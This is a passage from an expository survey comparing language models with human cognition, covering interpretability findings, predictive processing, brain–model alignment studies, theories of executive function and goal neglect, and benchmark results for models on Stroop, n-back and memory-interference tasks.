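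Gurnee and colleagues tested this account by interfering with the count. When they deleted the part of the activity that carried it, predictions became much worse only where a line break was due. When they replaced the activity for 42 characters with the average activity for another number, the model's line-break predictions changed accordingly. They also used the account to design an illusion. Programmers' records of changes to code contain the marker "@@", after which a new count may begin. Inserting "@@" in ordinary text, with the line length unchanged, drew some of the counting operations away from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction. Because the account predicted a new mistake, this result supports it more strongly than a fit to known successes would. Most of the other 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect.

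*The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* traces how the same skill develops in a small transformer. Early in training, deleting the activity that would later carry the count made no difference. Training to predict produced the counting structure at about the time the network began to predict line breaks accurately, and the network then came to depend on it.

Line-breaking is literally a next-token task, and the model does it by measuring and comparing. The skill is closer to perception than to reasoning, since a person can fit words onto a birthday card with hardly any thought. Lindsey and colleagues found a better example of reasoning when they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced them with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".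 This shows that the model had used an intermediate conclusion to reach "Austin", although a more direct association between Dallas and Austin also contributed.

Alexander writes that the procedures in both people and models look like "good, normal thinking", such as carrying the one. Claude 3.5 Haiku uses a real method of addition, but not the one taught in school. For 36 + 59, one path through the network estimated the total at about 92, while another computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95.

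### Predictive processing in the brain

Predictive processing, also called predictive coding, is the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and uses the difference between prediction and input to revise its picture of the world. Neuroscientists call that difference the prediction error. Suppose someone lifts a milk carton they believe to be full. The brain predicts a certain weight, the carton comes up too fast, and the error leads the person to conclude that it is nearly empty. In a simple version of the calculation,

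new estimate = old estimate + rate × (input − old estimate)

If the person expects 1,000 grams, feels 400, and the rate is 0.5, the estimate falls to 700 grams. A second comparison brings it to 550.

In the full theory, such comparisons happen at many levels of the brain. Higher areas send hypotheses about the causes of the input down to lower areas, which test them against the input they receive and send the errors back up. *Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function With Generative Modeling* (2024) explains that this saves effort because the brain can concentrate on what it did not expect.

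Training a language model involves a similar subtraction. In the kettle example, the network gave "tea" a probability of 77 per cent and "coffee" 17. If the text continues with "tea", the error is 100 − 77 = 23 points for "tea" and 0 − 17 = −17 for "coffee", and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to shrink both errors. One difference is that the brain is thought to use prediction errors all the time, to perceive as well as to learn. A language model in ordinary use keeps its weights fixed and receives no error signal when its last token is wrong.

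When an experimenter plays a regular series of tones and leaves one out, the listener's brain responds to the gap even though no sound has reached the ear, which is good evidence that brains predict. *Recursive Gaussian Processes and the Bayesian Brain* (2026) describes these responses as particularly striking support for the theory. They show that some brain circuits predict, but not that prediction is the organising principle of the whole brain, which is the version of the theory Alexander uses.

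That larger claim is contested. Researchers use "predictive coding" for several different proposals, and some have asked whether the general theory is testable. *Ontology-constrained multi-LLM scoring of hypothesis support in the predictive processing literature* (2026) cites papers called *Is predictive coding falsifiable?* and *Testable or bust*. The worry is that a theorist could label almost any brain response either a prediction or an error, so no result would count against the theory. Supporters have also extended the theory well beyond perception, for example to dreams, which some explain as prediction without sensory input.

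If the general theory were false, Alexander's comparison between people and models would be much weaker. His objection to the "only a next-token predictor" argument would still hold, because it depends only on the claim that a training goal does not determine the procedure learned, and the line-break study supports that claim without reference to brains.

### Matches between model activity and brain activity

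Researchers can compare brains and models more directly by giving both the same sentences. They record brain activity while people read or listen, then fit a formula that predicts the recordings from the language model's internal activity on the same text, and test the formula on new sentences. Martin Schrimpf and colleagues reported in 2021 that the best transformers accounted for nearly 100 per cent of the explainable variation in some recordings of people reading sentences. Explainable variation excludes noise, which makes up a large part of the signal, so the models predicted much less of the total variation.

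Later work has made such figures harder to interpret. *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations* (Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki, 2026) cites earlier results showing that even untrained transformers can score highly. Shuffling the words of a sentence often lowers the scores only modestly. One reanalysis found that the meanings of individual words and the rate at which they appeared accounted for most of what transformers could explain.

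Better models are not necessarily closer to the brain either. Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues, whose work the magazine Foom summarised, followed models through training and compared them with the brain's language network, the regions that process language. The match peaked fairly early, while the models' abilities kept improving. Neuroscientists generally find that people solve logic and arithmetic problems largely outside the language network, so this result is not very surprising, and a match with that network is little evidence about reasoning.

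Fodor and colleagues designed their own experiment to separate the effects of a sentence's words from those of its structure. Thirty people read 108 sentences in a brain scanner. Some pairs of sentences used the same words in different roles, as in "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director" and "The director brought the cameraman to the equipment". For every pair, the researchers measured the similarity between the two patterns of brain activity and between a model's two representations, then correlated the two measures. Another 502 people rated how similar the sentences were in meaning.

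Across all 5,778 pairs, transformers matched the brain about as well as a crude method that averages word meanings and ignores word order. The table gives the correlations for the 918 pairs that share many words, where structure matters most.

| How the sentence is represented | Correlation with activity in the language network | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average of word meanings, ignoring order | −0.204 | 0.437 |
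| Transformers (average of five) | −0.045 | 0.661 |
| Graph of the relations between words | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Word meanings sorted by role (who did what to whom) | 0.070 | 0.683 |

A negative figure means that pairs the model treated as more alike tended to produce less similar brain activity. Transformers gave too little weight to the swap of roles between the cameraman and the director. Fodor and colleagues conclude that transformers do not combine words and structure into a representation of the whole sentence the way the brain does.

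The researchers stress that their finding concerns representations, not understanding. When they asked GPT-4 to rate the similarity of these pairs, its answers correlated at 0.838 with people's ratings, better than any method in the table. GPT-4 had also sorted the words by role for the representation that best matched brain activity. The five transformers in the average were mostly small networks built to summarise a sentence as one vector, and none was a reasoning model. The best correlation with brain activity was only 0.070, and the correlation for people's similarity ratings was close to zero. Matching brain activity is therefore a doubtful test of whether a model grasps meaning, though the result does give a reason not to infer brain-like processing from fluent language.

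### Acting on the world and learning from reward

People can act to find out what they want to know. Someone who can't tell whether a pan is hot holds a hand above it, and a toddler drops a spoon again and again to see what happens. Because people choose what to change, they can separate causes from coincidences. A base model in training, by contrast, receives text that people have already written, and its predictions do not affect which passage comes next.

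Some supporters of predictive processing try to include action in the theory. They say people act to make their predictions come true. For example, a person predicts the feeling of a raised arm, and the arm goes up. Critics ask why a creature that wanted only to avoid prediction errors would not stay in a dark, quiet room where nothing unexpected happens. Supporters usually answer that a living body expects food and warmth, so hunger is itself a prediction error. This answers the objection by building aims into the predictions, but a base model has nothing that corresponds to hunger.

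Reinforcement learning brings language models part of the way towards aims and action. After this training, the probability a model assigns to a token reflects how much that token has helped earn reward, as well as how often it would come next in similar text. Comparing token prediction with the prediction of sensations therefore covers only part of how current models learn.

Training a model with rewards may also affect planning. When a model trains on existing text, the text supplies the correct next word at every step, so a model that favoured "a" before "accountant" still continues from "an". When it learns from its own output, it has to continue from its own "a". Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this may put more pressure on models to plan. Consistent with this suggestion, Maar and colleagues found that instruction-trained models generally scored higher than base models on their measures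 of planning. But instruction training usually includes imitation of example answers as well as reward, so the comparison cannot show which made the difference.

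## Executive function in people and its possible counterparts in models

Psychologists call the abilities that keep thought and action on a goal executive function, or cognitive control. For example, someone following a planned route to the station needs it to avoid taking a more familiar turning. Sceptics often say this is what language models lack, because a model seems to have habits of speech and nothing that supervises them. Testing that claim fairly requires a definition of executive function that doesn't mention brains.

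### Inhibition, updating and shifting

Miyake, Friedman and colleagues (2000), in *The Unity and Diversity of Executive Functions*, describe executive functions as general-purpose mechanisms that regulate other mental processes. They studied three:

- Inhibition means deliberately holding back a dominant or automatic response. In the Stroop task, a person sees the word "green" printed in red and has to say "red", although reading the word comes more easily.
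- Updating means checking new information for relevance to the task and replacing items in working memory that no longer matter. In one task, 15 words appeared one after another, and participants had to report the last metal, the last country and so on.
- Shifting means moving back and forth between tasks or rules. Participants worked down a list of numbers, adding three to one and subtracting three from the next, and the researchers measured how much longer this took than only adding or only subtracting.

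These definitions are narrower than the everyday words. Remembering a phone number is storage, not updating. An artificial neuron that lowers the activity of another neuron does not perform inhibition in this sense, because its effect is not deliberate. "Deliberate" is hard to apply to a model, so a definition of inhibition that covers both people and models would require that the habitual response is suppressed because of the current goal, and that it would not have been suppressed under a different one.

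Any test of control also tests whatever is being controlled, so a slow reader and a person with poor inhibition may both get unusual Stroop results. Miyake and colleagues gave 137 students three tasks for each function and used statistics to isolate what those tasks had in common. *The role of prefrontal cortex in cognitive control and executive function* (Friedman and Robbins, 2021) reports that scores on individual tasks correlated weakly, between −0.05 and 0.34, but the underlying abilities correlated between 0.42 and 0.63. The three functions are therefore related but distinct.

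Later studies changed this account somewhat. Friedman and Robbins describe one ability common to all the tasks, one specific to updating and one specific to shifting, with little or nothing specific to inhibition. This may be because people resist a habit mainly by strengthening the response they want, a possibility Miyake and colleagues had already allowed for. If so, searching a model for a mechanism that suppresses unwanted responses may be the wrong way to look for inhibition.

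### Norman and Shallice's supervisory system

In *Attention to Action*, Norman and Shallice (1980) proposed a mechanism for overriding habit. A schema is a stored routine for an action, such as brushing an insect off one's arm. Its activation rises when the situation matches its triggers, and the schema takes control once its activation passes a threshold. Schemas that need the same hand or the same mental resources compete, which Norman and Shallice call contention scheduling. They think this process controls most everyday actions unaided.

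In Norman and Shallice's model, a supervisory attentional system steps in when competition between action schemas is likely to go wrong. They list five such situations: planning, dealing with unexpected errors, new or poorly learned actions, danger or difficulty, and resisting a strong habit or temptation. The system adds activation to some schemas and removes it from others, but the competition still selects the action. A strongly triggered schema can still win, which is why the written word intrudes in the Stroop task even when people try to ignore it.

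When supervision lapses, a familiar routine can take over from the intended one. Norman and Shallice mention a man who went to his garage to drive to work and found that he had put on his boots and gardening jacket. In an example from William James, a man went to his bedroom to change for dinner and ended up undressed and ready for bed. One of the two researchers decided against another bite of a very rich dessert, lost concentration for a moment and ate it.

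Each man in these stories carried out a complicated, sensible routine that did not serve his goal at the time. People, like models, can therefore produce long, well-organised behaviour during a lapse of control. But supervision is slow, and people perform a practised skill less smoothly when they attend closely to each step.

### How prefrontal activity holds a goal

The prefrontal cortex is the front part of the frontal lobes. *An Integrative Theory of Prefrontal Cortex Function* (Miller and Cohen, 2001) proposes that neurons there maintain a pattern of activity that represents a goal and the means of reaching it. Their signals to much of the rest of the brain favour the pathways that suit the goal.

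They give the example of a visitor to England about to cross a street. The visitor's habit is to look left, but in England the nearest traffic comes from the right. Signs and surroundings activate a pattern of prefrontal activity that represents being in England, and that pattern strengthens the weaker response of looking right. The visitor may cross several streets correctly, then look left again if the prefrontal activity dies away. After enough practice, looking right becomes a habit and no longer needs prefrontal support.

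According to Miller and Cohen, a system of this kind must maintain a goal through distractions but drop it when circumstances change. It must also have access to many kinds of information and be able to learn new goals. It has to do all this without a further controller inside it, because a theory that relied on such a controller, which philosophers call a homunculus, or little person in the head, would still have to explain how that controller works.

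### Patients who know the rule and break it

Even massive prefrontal damage can leave sensation, perception and movement intact. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, people sort cards by colour, shape or number, and the correct rule changes from time to time. Patients with frontal damage usually learn the first rule without much difficulty, but they tend to keep using it after the rule changes, even when the examiner tells them they are wrong. In *Model-based lesion mapping of cognitive control using the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test*, Gläscher, Adolphs and Tranel (2019) studied 328 people with brain lesions and linked these repeated errors to damage in the right prefrontal cortex.

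Frontal patients can also be unusually distractible, which looks like the opposite of getting stuck. Norman and Shallice explain both by the loss of supervision. Without it, the most active schema controls behaviour, so behaviour gets stuck when one schema is much stronger than the rest and keeps switching when several are equally strong.

Some patients can state a rule and still fail to follow it. The psychologist John Duncan and colleagues named this goal neglect. *Towards Validation of a New Computerised Test of Goal Neglect* quotes their definition: "disregard of a task requirement even though it has been understood and remembered". It can leave a person unable to manage cooking a meal while their general intelligence is almost unaffected. *Brenda Milner*, a review of the neuropsychologist's work, describes a test in which people had five minutes to draw as many doodles as they could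 that did not represent anything. Her patients with right frontal damage drew few designs, repeated similar ones and often broke the rule by drawing recognisable things such as stick people.

Healthy people neglect goals too. In Duncan's letter-monitoring task, people follow several rules while letters and numbers appear in quick succession. Some participants can report all the instructions before and after the task but fail to follow some of them during it. Duncan and colleagues suggest that people turn instructions into a "task model" of limited capacity, according to *The effect of high-frequency rTMS over left DLPFC and fluid abilities*. As the instructions get more complicated, some drop out or get too little weight.

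People can thus know a rule without it controlling what they do. Likewise, a language model may break an instruction that it understood, so its ability to repeat its instructions accurately does not show that it will follow them.

### Control and habit as a problem of compression

Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, offer a formal account of why a mind would have both habits and control. They begin with a general principle of learning, that the best model M of some data D makes this total as small as possible:

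L(M) + L(D | M)

L stands for description length, measured in bits. Suppose someone wants to record how a colleague travelled to work over a year. "By bus, except on 3 March and 9 May" is much shorter than a list of every journey. "By bus" is the model, and the exceptions are what the model fails to predict.

Moskovitz and colleagues apply the same idea to behaviour. A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. Their artificial agent has a control policy π, which determines what it does, and a simpler default policy π₀, which summarises what it usually does. Training maximises

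E_π[R] − λ[L(π₀) + L(π | π₀)]

E_π[R] is the reward that the agent can expect from following π, and λ sets how much simplicity counts against reward. L(π₀) is the complexity of the default policy. L(π | π₀) is the cost of departing from it, which for a single choice is

Σ π(a) log₂ [π(a) / π₀(a)]

summed over the possible actions a. Suppose that the word "red" appears in blue ink and the task is to name the ink. With invented figures, the default policy says "red" with a probability of 95 per cent and "blue" with 5, and the control policy has the two reversed. The cost is then about 3.8 bits. If the ink had also been red, both policies would have favoured "red" equally and the cost would have been zero. The agent therefore has a reason to override its habit only when the extra reward is worth the cost. In a simulated Stroop experiment, it preferred blocks of trials with fewer clashes between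 word and ink, much as people avoid mentally demanding work.

The researchers also simulated brain damage. They trained an agent to go to whichever of two places a cue indicated, and the cue indicated one place more often than the other. When they removed the network that carried out the control policy, the agent always went to the place the cue had indicated more often. The default network had received the cue throughout its training but had learned to ignore it.

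The simulation reproduces an important feature of frontal damage, and the theory explains why habits should be simple. The work provides less evidence about whether control needs its own machinery, because the researchers built the agent with two networks from the start. The networks had the same design and received the same information, but random noise in one network's connections made it habitual by pushing it towards simpler rules.

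### Reading and talking without concentrating

Sarah Constantin's 2019 essay on GPT-2 also concerns habit, but in readers. Constantin noticed that the samples OpenAI had selected for publication looked entirely normal when skimmed but did not make sense when read carefully. In a battle scene in the style of Tolkien, for example, "the morning mist cleared, and the day turned to dusk". A sample on Spanish history, which interested Constantin, was obviously absurd, while one about video games, which did not, seemed fine. Some acquaintances could not find anything wrong even when asked to look. Constantin concluded that GPT-2 could pass for human when readers were not paying attention, and suspected that machine learning had mastered effortless pattern recognition but not effortful attention.

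Constantin drew on the economist Robin Hanson, who uses "babbling" to mean talk that relies on simple associations between words and ideas. Hanson says that most students learn which terms go together and which have pleasant connotations, and then get exam questions wrong when the answer that sounds right differs from the one that follows from the theory. He thinks much polite conversation requires only these simple associations.

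One commenter offered Constantin a more charitable explanation of human reading. Readers often miss a repeated "the" because they correct it without noticing, and they may do the same with meaning. Someone who skims a contradictory story builds a consistent picture that differs from the text. Another reader reported blaming the nonsense in the samples on a sloppy writer. On this account, readers supply much of the sense that GPT-2's text seemed to make.

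The reply is plausible, and it exposes a gap in the comparison. Constantin's evidence is anecdotal, and it concerns the errors people miss when they are inattentive, which may differ from the errors they make. A reader may overlook a sunset in the morning but never write one. Hanson's exam question is more widely useful because the habitual answer conflicts with the correct one, as in the Stroop task. Fluent talk on a familiar subject doesn't show whether a student or a model understands it or is babbling.

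### Aphasia and the separation of language from reasoning

Aphasia is a loss of language after brain damage, often from a stroke. In 2005, Rosemary Varley and colleagues described three men with aphasia who had severe difficulties with grammar. The men struggled with sentences such as "The boy chased the girl", where word order determines who did what, but they could still solve problems with brackets and do subtractions in which the order of the numbers matters. They followed rules of arithmetic that they could hardly have put into words, whereas a patient with goal neglect can state a rule but fail to follow it.

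Buckner, in *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, discusses related research by Evelina Fedorenko, Kyle Mahowald and others, who think that most human understanding and reasoning happens outside the brain's language system. Buckner suggests treating a language model as a model of that system rather than of a whole mind. The research gives good reason not to infer reasoning from fluency. But it cannot show that models don't reason, because the brain's language system is one part among many, whereas a language model is a whole network that training may shape in any way that helps it predict text or earn reward.

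Takamitsu Watanabe of the University of Tokyo has compared language models with receptive aphasia, also called Wernicke's aphasia. People with this condition speak fluently but often make little sense, and they have trouble understanding others. Watanabe saw a likeness to chatbots that confidently state falsehoods. According to Neuroscience News' *AI Chatbots Mirror a Human Brain Disorder*, the method treats a pattern of activity as a ball rolling over a landscape, and measures how often the ball moves between hollows and how long it stays in each. In receptive aphasia, both measures fell into two separate clusters, while in expressive aphasia, which mainly affects speaking, they were spread most evenly. Four models (ALBERT, GPT-2, Llama-3.1 and a Japanese version of Llama) showed a strongly polarised pattern like that of receptive aphasia.

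The similarity is between two statistical summaries, which can match even when the systems behind them work quite differently. The brain recordings came from people at rest, not people talking, and none of the four models was a reasoning model. The symptoms differ too, since a chatbot that invents a book title usually does so in clear prose, in answer to a question it has interpreted correctly. Watanabe says, "We're not saying chatbots have brain damage". The proposal is that models may be stuck in rigid internal patterns that limit how flexibly they use stored knowledge.

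### Candidate controllers in language models

The argument against executive control in models is that control requires a separate controller, and a language model doesn't have one. Buckner defends something close to the second premise for "pure" language models, meaning base models such as GPT-3. In Buckner's view, they lack the executive abilities that would keep their plans stable and consistent over time, and they readily switch sides when a user insists that they are wrong. A chatbot may answer an insult angrily, but once the insult is deleted from the context, its replies are no longer angry.

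The deletion example is weak evidence because the context serves as the model's working memory. Deleting the insult is like erasing a person's memory of it, and that person would have little reason to stay angry. Buckner's other complaint, about switching sides, is harder to answer. The model's earlier statement is still in the context when it switches, so it has failed to maintain a position under pressure.

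Instructions in the context are the most obvious counterpart of a goal. Companies usually place a hidden system prompt before the user's words to set the model's manner and limits. This prompt stays available for every later token, whereas the English visitor's prefrontal activity can fade. Buckner thinks system prompts and longer contexts probably work around the problem without solving it as humans do. An instruction can also be present without influencing the output, as in goal neglect, so something has to connect it to the choice of each token.

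In a transformer, attention makes that connection, since it can carry information from "name the ink, not the word" to the position where the model is about to answer. Suppose that without the instruction, the word "red" in blue ink gives "red" a score of 4 and "blue" a score of 2. Softmax converts these scores to probabilities of 88 and 12 per cent. If the instruction adds 4 points to "blue", the probabilities reverse. If it adds only 1, "red" still leads with 73 per cent. These invented figures show how a goal can bias a competition between responses without directly selecting the response, as Norman and Shallice describe. Attention weights alone do not amount to control, because they carry irrelevant information just as readily, and a heavy weight on an instruction doesn't show how it affects the answer.

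Training can also produce habits that support control, such as the "wait" that reasoning models learn to write before rechecking a step. Standard reinforcement learning changes the network's weights during training and leaves no separate controller running afterwards, although *How LLMs are and are not like the brain* (Sam, 2024) describes it as a module that adjusts each word towards a goal while the model is writing. Checking one's work can itself be a habit, as when a driver looks in the mirror without thinking or a model writes "wait" at regular intervals whatever the task. It becomes control when the check depends on the current aim, as when a model stops because the user asked for metres and it has been working in feet.

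Writing to oneself has the best claim to a human parallel. Young children often talk aloud when nobody is listening. Jean Piaget thought this was immature conversation, which children grow out of. Lev Vygotsky thought it helped them direct their own behaviour and later turned into silent inner speech. In Buckner's example, a rhyme about rabbit ears helps a child who is learning to tie shoes remember the order of the steps and keep the aim in mind. A chain of thought could work in the same way. If a model writes "the question is about the ink", that sentence becomes part of the context and can influence everything that follows. Unlike a system prompt, the sentence comes from the model, which can revise it as the work proceeds. Researchers have to test in each case whether the written reasoning guides the answer.

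The last candidate is an agent's harness, which can do work that psychologists would recognise as executive. It can prevent an unwanted action by blocking a command to delete files, update memory by replacing old notes with a newer summary, and make the model change task by giving it the next job on a list. The harness really is a separate controller, made of ordinary software, although it may follow fixed rules that take no account of what the task requires.

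### Whether control must be a separate part

The first premise, that control requires a separate controller, is doubtful even for people. The best evidence for this premise is that frontal damage can take away control while leaving habits and knowledge largely intact, which would be surprising if the same tissue did everything. But Miyake and colleagues warn against treating "frontal" and "executive" as synonyms. Some patients with frontal damage have no difficulty with the standard tests of executive function, and some with damage elsewhere do very badly.

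Neuroscientists disagree about how the brain is organised for control. Friedman and Robbins describe one view in which the same prefrontal neurons adapt to many different tasks, and another in which different prefrontal regions have different jobs. On a third view, control emerges from interactions between brain networks, with no particular area in charge. If the third view is right, the argument against models would also imply that people lack executive control.

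The homunculus problem supports the same conclusion. A theory of control must eventually explain control through parts that are not controllers, or it leaves control unexplained. So the absence of a supervisor among a transformer's layers doesn't show that the network as a whole lacks control.

A better test is to keep the material the same, change only the instruction, and check whether the model now gives the correct response instead of a stronger, usual one. Researchers can then add distractions and see how long the model keeps responding correctly. They could also imitate a lesion by suppressing the internal activity that carries the instruction. If the model returned to its usual response but kept its knowledge, it would have a control process that researchers could separate from its habits, whether or not that process had its own location in the network.

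### Control that comes from a harness or a user

People with frontal damage can do much better with outside help. Moskovitz and colleagues describe patients with prefrontal damage who had trouble finding their way to a new destination and often went to a familiar place instead. They did better when researchers frequently reminded them of the destination or asked them to keep repeating it aloud. An uninformative warning signal did not help, so the patients needed the goal itself and not just an alert.

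A healthy person who writes a shopping list and looks at it in the shop still seems to have executive function, because they decide to make the list, remember to consult it and notice what is missing from the basket. The researcher did most of this controlling for the patients, so it would be odd to say that the reminders restored their executive function.

Where the goal came from matters less. Participants in a Stroop experiment get their goal from the experimenter, and nobody concludes that they lack executive control. Likewise, getting a goal from a user does not show that a model lacks control. But if the user also has to point out that the model has edited the wrong file, the user is doing the monitoring for it, even if the model then repairs the error.

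Whether a harness's contribution counts depends on which system is being assessed. Stored notes and automatic tests are part of the agent product, just as pilots' checklists are part of how an airline flies its planes. A claim about the model alone has to leave out whatever the harness did. Notes can involve both, because the harness stores them but the model may decide what to write and when to read it. Removing one support at a time would show how much each contributes.

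People and models may differ more deeply in where their aims come from. Sam argues that a person's aims in conversation draw on feelings, bodily states and the history of a relationship, and that the signals used to train models are very thin by comparison. Sam wrote this about chatbots in January 2024, but the contrast with a living body still holds. This difference concerns motivation more than executive control, since a person can apply good executive control to a dull task that somebody else has set.

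### The argument from episodic memory

Park (2026), in *Position*, argues that human-level executive control needs a kind of memory that language models don't have. Psychologists distinguish implicit memory, which includes skills and habits, from explicit memory of facts and events. Episodic memory is the part of explicit memory that records particular experiences with their time and place. It depends on the hippocampus, a brain structure that can store an event after a single exposure.

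Park thinks that language models learn implicitly. Training adjusts their weights slightly in response to errors, over very many examples, and the trained network then responds automatically to its input. Executive function, by contrast, draws on episodic memory, because people plan by recalling past events and recombining them to imagine what might happen next. Park accepts that models can plan within their context, which corresponds to working memory, but a 1,000-page book or a year-long project divided into daily tasks won't fit there. Park also says that inhibition and task-switching are not prominent in current models because, without episodic memory, models don't need them.

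The last claim does not fit the definitions psychologists use. Someone naming the ink colour of a word has to resist reading the word within about a second, which requires no memory of past events. People with severe amnesia can often follow a rule for as long as they keep it in mind. Some of Park's evidence is also indirect. One study Park cites found that people with Down syndrome who did poorly on explicit memory tasks also had weaker working memory and flexibility, but the condition could impair explicit memory and these other abilities without one depending on the other.

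The argument is stronger for long projects. A person who returns to a half-finished report after a month needs to know what they had decided and why. A model keeps no such record on its own, but a harness can store dated notes of what the agent tried and the results, which serve some of the functions of episodic memory. Park calls for more than such notes, including storage after one exposure, separation of similar events and recovery of a whole memory from a fragment. Searchable notes already provide immediate storage. They sometimes allow recovery from a fragment, but only if the model wrote down the right detail and searches for it later.

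Park proposes tests for explicit memory inside the model. In one, the model would have to track a rapidly changing situation over a long period without writing the current state into the text. This would be a fair test of what the network can retain internally. But people who manage long projects write things down, so it would be a poor test of whether an agent can manage one.

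## Tests of executive control on people and models

Researchers have adapted many tests of executive function for language models. In most of them the easiest response is sometimes wrong, so habit alone doesn't earn a good score. But adapting a test can change what it measures, because people usually work under time pressure and from memory, while a model usually has no time limit and can read the whole history of the test in its context.

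### Naming colours in a picture

In the Stroop task for models, the model is shown a picture of colour words and has to name the ink colours. Patel, Wang and Fan (2025), in *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*, tested how well models do this as the list of words gets longer. In their main tests, they showed GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two models from 2024, pictures containing between one and forty words. In some lists every word matched its ink colour, in some none did, and some were a mixture. Others used neutral office words or rows of Xs.

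The finished study appeared in June 2026. According to the journal's press release, PNAS Nexus' *AI fails classic attention test*, GPT-4o named 91 per cent of the colours correctly with five mismatched words, 57 per cent with ten and 15 per cent with forty. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy was stable up to twenty words but fell to 24 per cent at forty. In mixed lists, the models got almost none of the mismatched words right. Dolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*, gives lower scores at forty words, 1 per cent for GPT-4o and 10 per cent for Claude, which may come from the mixed lists. People answer more slowly when a word and its ink colour differ, but they stay accurate on long lists.

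The models were nearly perfect at reading the words and at naming the colours of the Xs, so they could identify colours and keep their place in a list. They failed when a readable word competed with the colour. This is good evidence of a failure to inhibit reading, but it doesn't show where in the system the failure occurs. Many models turn a picture into vectors before combining it with the instructions, and a readable word might obscure its own colour at that stage.

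Patel told Dolan that transformer attention can only softly constrain reading, whereas human executive control imposes a hard constraint. In Norman and Shallice's theory, human control is also soft, because a strong habit can still override it. On that theory, people and GPT-4o would differ in how strong their control is and how well they sustain it, which is a smaller difference than one having control and the other lacking it.

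The researchers tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in September 2025, with a smaller sample. According to TechRadar, they found only "slight" improvements. Digital Today mentions an exception in which GPT-5 solved the test almost perfectly by a different method. Patel says some models occasionally wrote and ran code, and tended to get everything right when they did.

Patel regards both code and written reasoning as ways of avoiding the test, like a person who blurs their vision so they can't read the words. The comparison fits a program that measures the colour of each pixel, because the program doesn't read the words and so has no conflict to resolve. It fits written reasoning less well, because a model that writes "name the ink" still has to find the ink colour in a picture full of readable words. Similarly, a person who mutters the instruction under their breath is still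 doing the task.

Patel also accepts that more training could let models handle longer lists, but thinks this would be a skill specific to the task. The paper's abstract, reproduced in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*, is less cautious. It calls transformer attention "fundamentally limited" in resolving conflict over long contexts. A study of five models cannot establish a limit on all transformers, particularly when some of the five could solve the problem another way.

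### Inhibition tests in text

Text-only tests can help show how much of the trouble comes from reading pictures. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 open models 13 psychological tasks in text and compared the results with published data on people. Their Stroop task replaces the ink color with a written label. For example, if the word RED is paired with the label "blue", the correct answer is "blue".

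People's accuracy in the original experiment fell from 97.6 per cent when word and colour agreed to 92.5 per cent when they conflicted. The models' accuracy fell from 92.6 to 55.5 per cent. On conflicting trials, the models answered with the word itself 38 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for people. The task had no pictures, so poor vision cannot be the only cause of the models' difficulty with competing words.

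However, larger models did much better. The table compares people with all 54 models and with the nine that have at least 27 billion parameters. In the flanker task, the participant reports the middle symbol of a row and ignores its neighbours, for example a left-pointing arrow among right-pointing ones. In go/no-go, the participant responds to one colour and holds back for the others. In operation span, the participant alternates between checking sums and memorising letters.

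| Measure (per cent) | People | All 54 models | Nine largest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroop: rise in errors when word and colour conflict | 5.1 | 37.1 | 9.4 |
| Flanker: rise in errors when neighbours conflict | 5.9 | 12.5 | 15.9 |
| Go/no-go: responses to a colour that required none | 21.4 | 25.4 | 0 |
| 2-back: false matches on ordinary letters | 7.1 | 32.8 | 42.2 |
| Operation span: letters recalled in the right position | 76.3 | 58.2 | 90.6 |

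For the largest models, the remaining gap in the Stroop task is small enough to be due to chance. This result doesn't contradict the collapse that Patel and colleagues found on long lists, because each item contained only one word. It suggests that a large model can usually resolve a single conflict but has difficulty doing so repeatedly.

The perfect go/no-go score does not mean that large models have better inhibition than people. People make mistakes on this task largely because they have to respond fast and their finger is already moving. A model writes PRESS or WITHHOLD with no deadline and no movement to stop. Hou and colleagues did not give the text versions to people, so the gaps in the table reflect both differences between people and models and differences between the original tests and the text versions.

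### Keeping track of recent information

In the n-back task, a participant sees one letter after another and says whether each matches the letter a fixed number of places earlier. In the 2-back version, the correct answer at the third letter of G, V, g is "match", because capitals don't matter. A lure is a letter that matches a recent one at the wrong distance, such as the second V in G, V, V.

The models in CogBattery could read all the earlier letters, yet they reported a match for 33 per cent of letters that were neither matches nor lures, compared with 7 per cent for people. The models also reported a match only 5 percentage points more often for true matches than for lures, compared with 37 points for people.

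Only the study's three reasoning models, which had just 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters, did better than people at telling true matches from lures. The other 51 models had to answer without intermediate steps. Three models are too few to prove that reasoning made the difference, but the result is a strong reason not to treat the average score as a limit on language models in general. Hou and colleagues also cite earlier work that found models sometimes fail at n-back because they misunderstand the instructions.

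In *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2026) tested six open models from 2024. All of them could repeat 50 digits almost perfectly, far beyond the human span. They did less well at reversing digits. On strings of 15, the best model got 83 per cent right and the worst got none, although people would typically get none right either.

The digits stay in the models' context, so recalling them is not evidence of a larger memory. In CogBattery's word-list test, people recalled an average of 7.2 out of 16 words after one presentation and improved by about 1.5 words each time they studied the list again. The models produced 13.5 words the first time and did not improve. The list was also still in their context, so their scores don't measure learning. But they produced many more words that weren't on the list than people did, which is a failure to use available information.

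In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) test updating when old information competes with new. A short version of the test reads "visual art: Braque; tools: hook remover; visual art: Pollock; landform: moraine". After more entries, the model has to give the latest value in each category. The full test used 46 randomly interleaved categories, with 3 to 400 values each. Psychologists call it proactive interference when earlier material disrupts memory for later material.

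Accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of updates:

accuracy ≈ a − b log₂(n)

Here n is the number of values per category, and a and b differ between models. Accuracy therefore falls by about the same number of percentage points each time n doubles. If a model lost 12 points between 10 and 20 updates, it would lose about another 12 between 20 and 40. Many medium-sized models went from perfect accuracy to zero at 400 updates, while the largest kept fairly high scores. Most wrong answers were earlier values from the right category.

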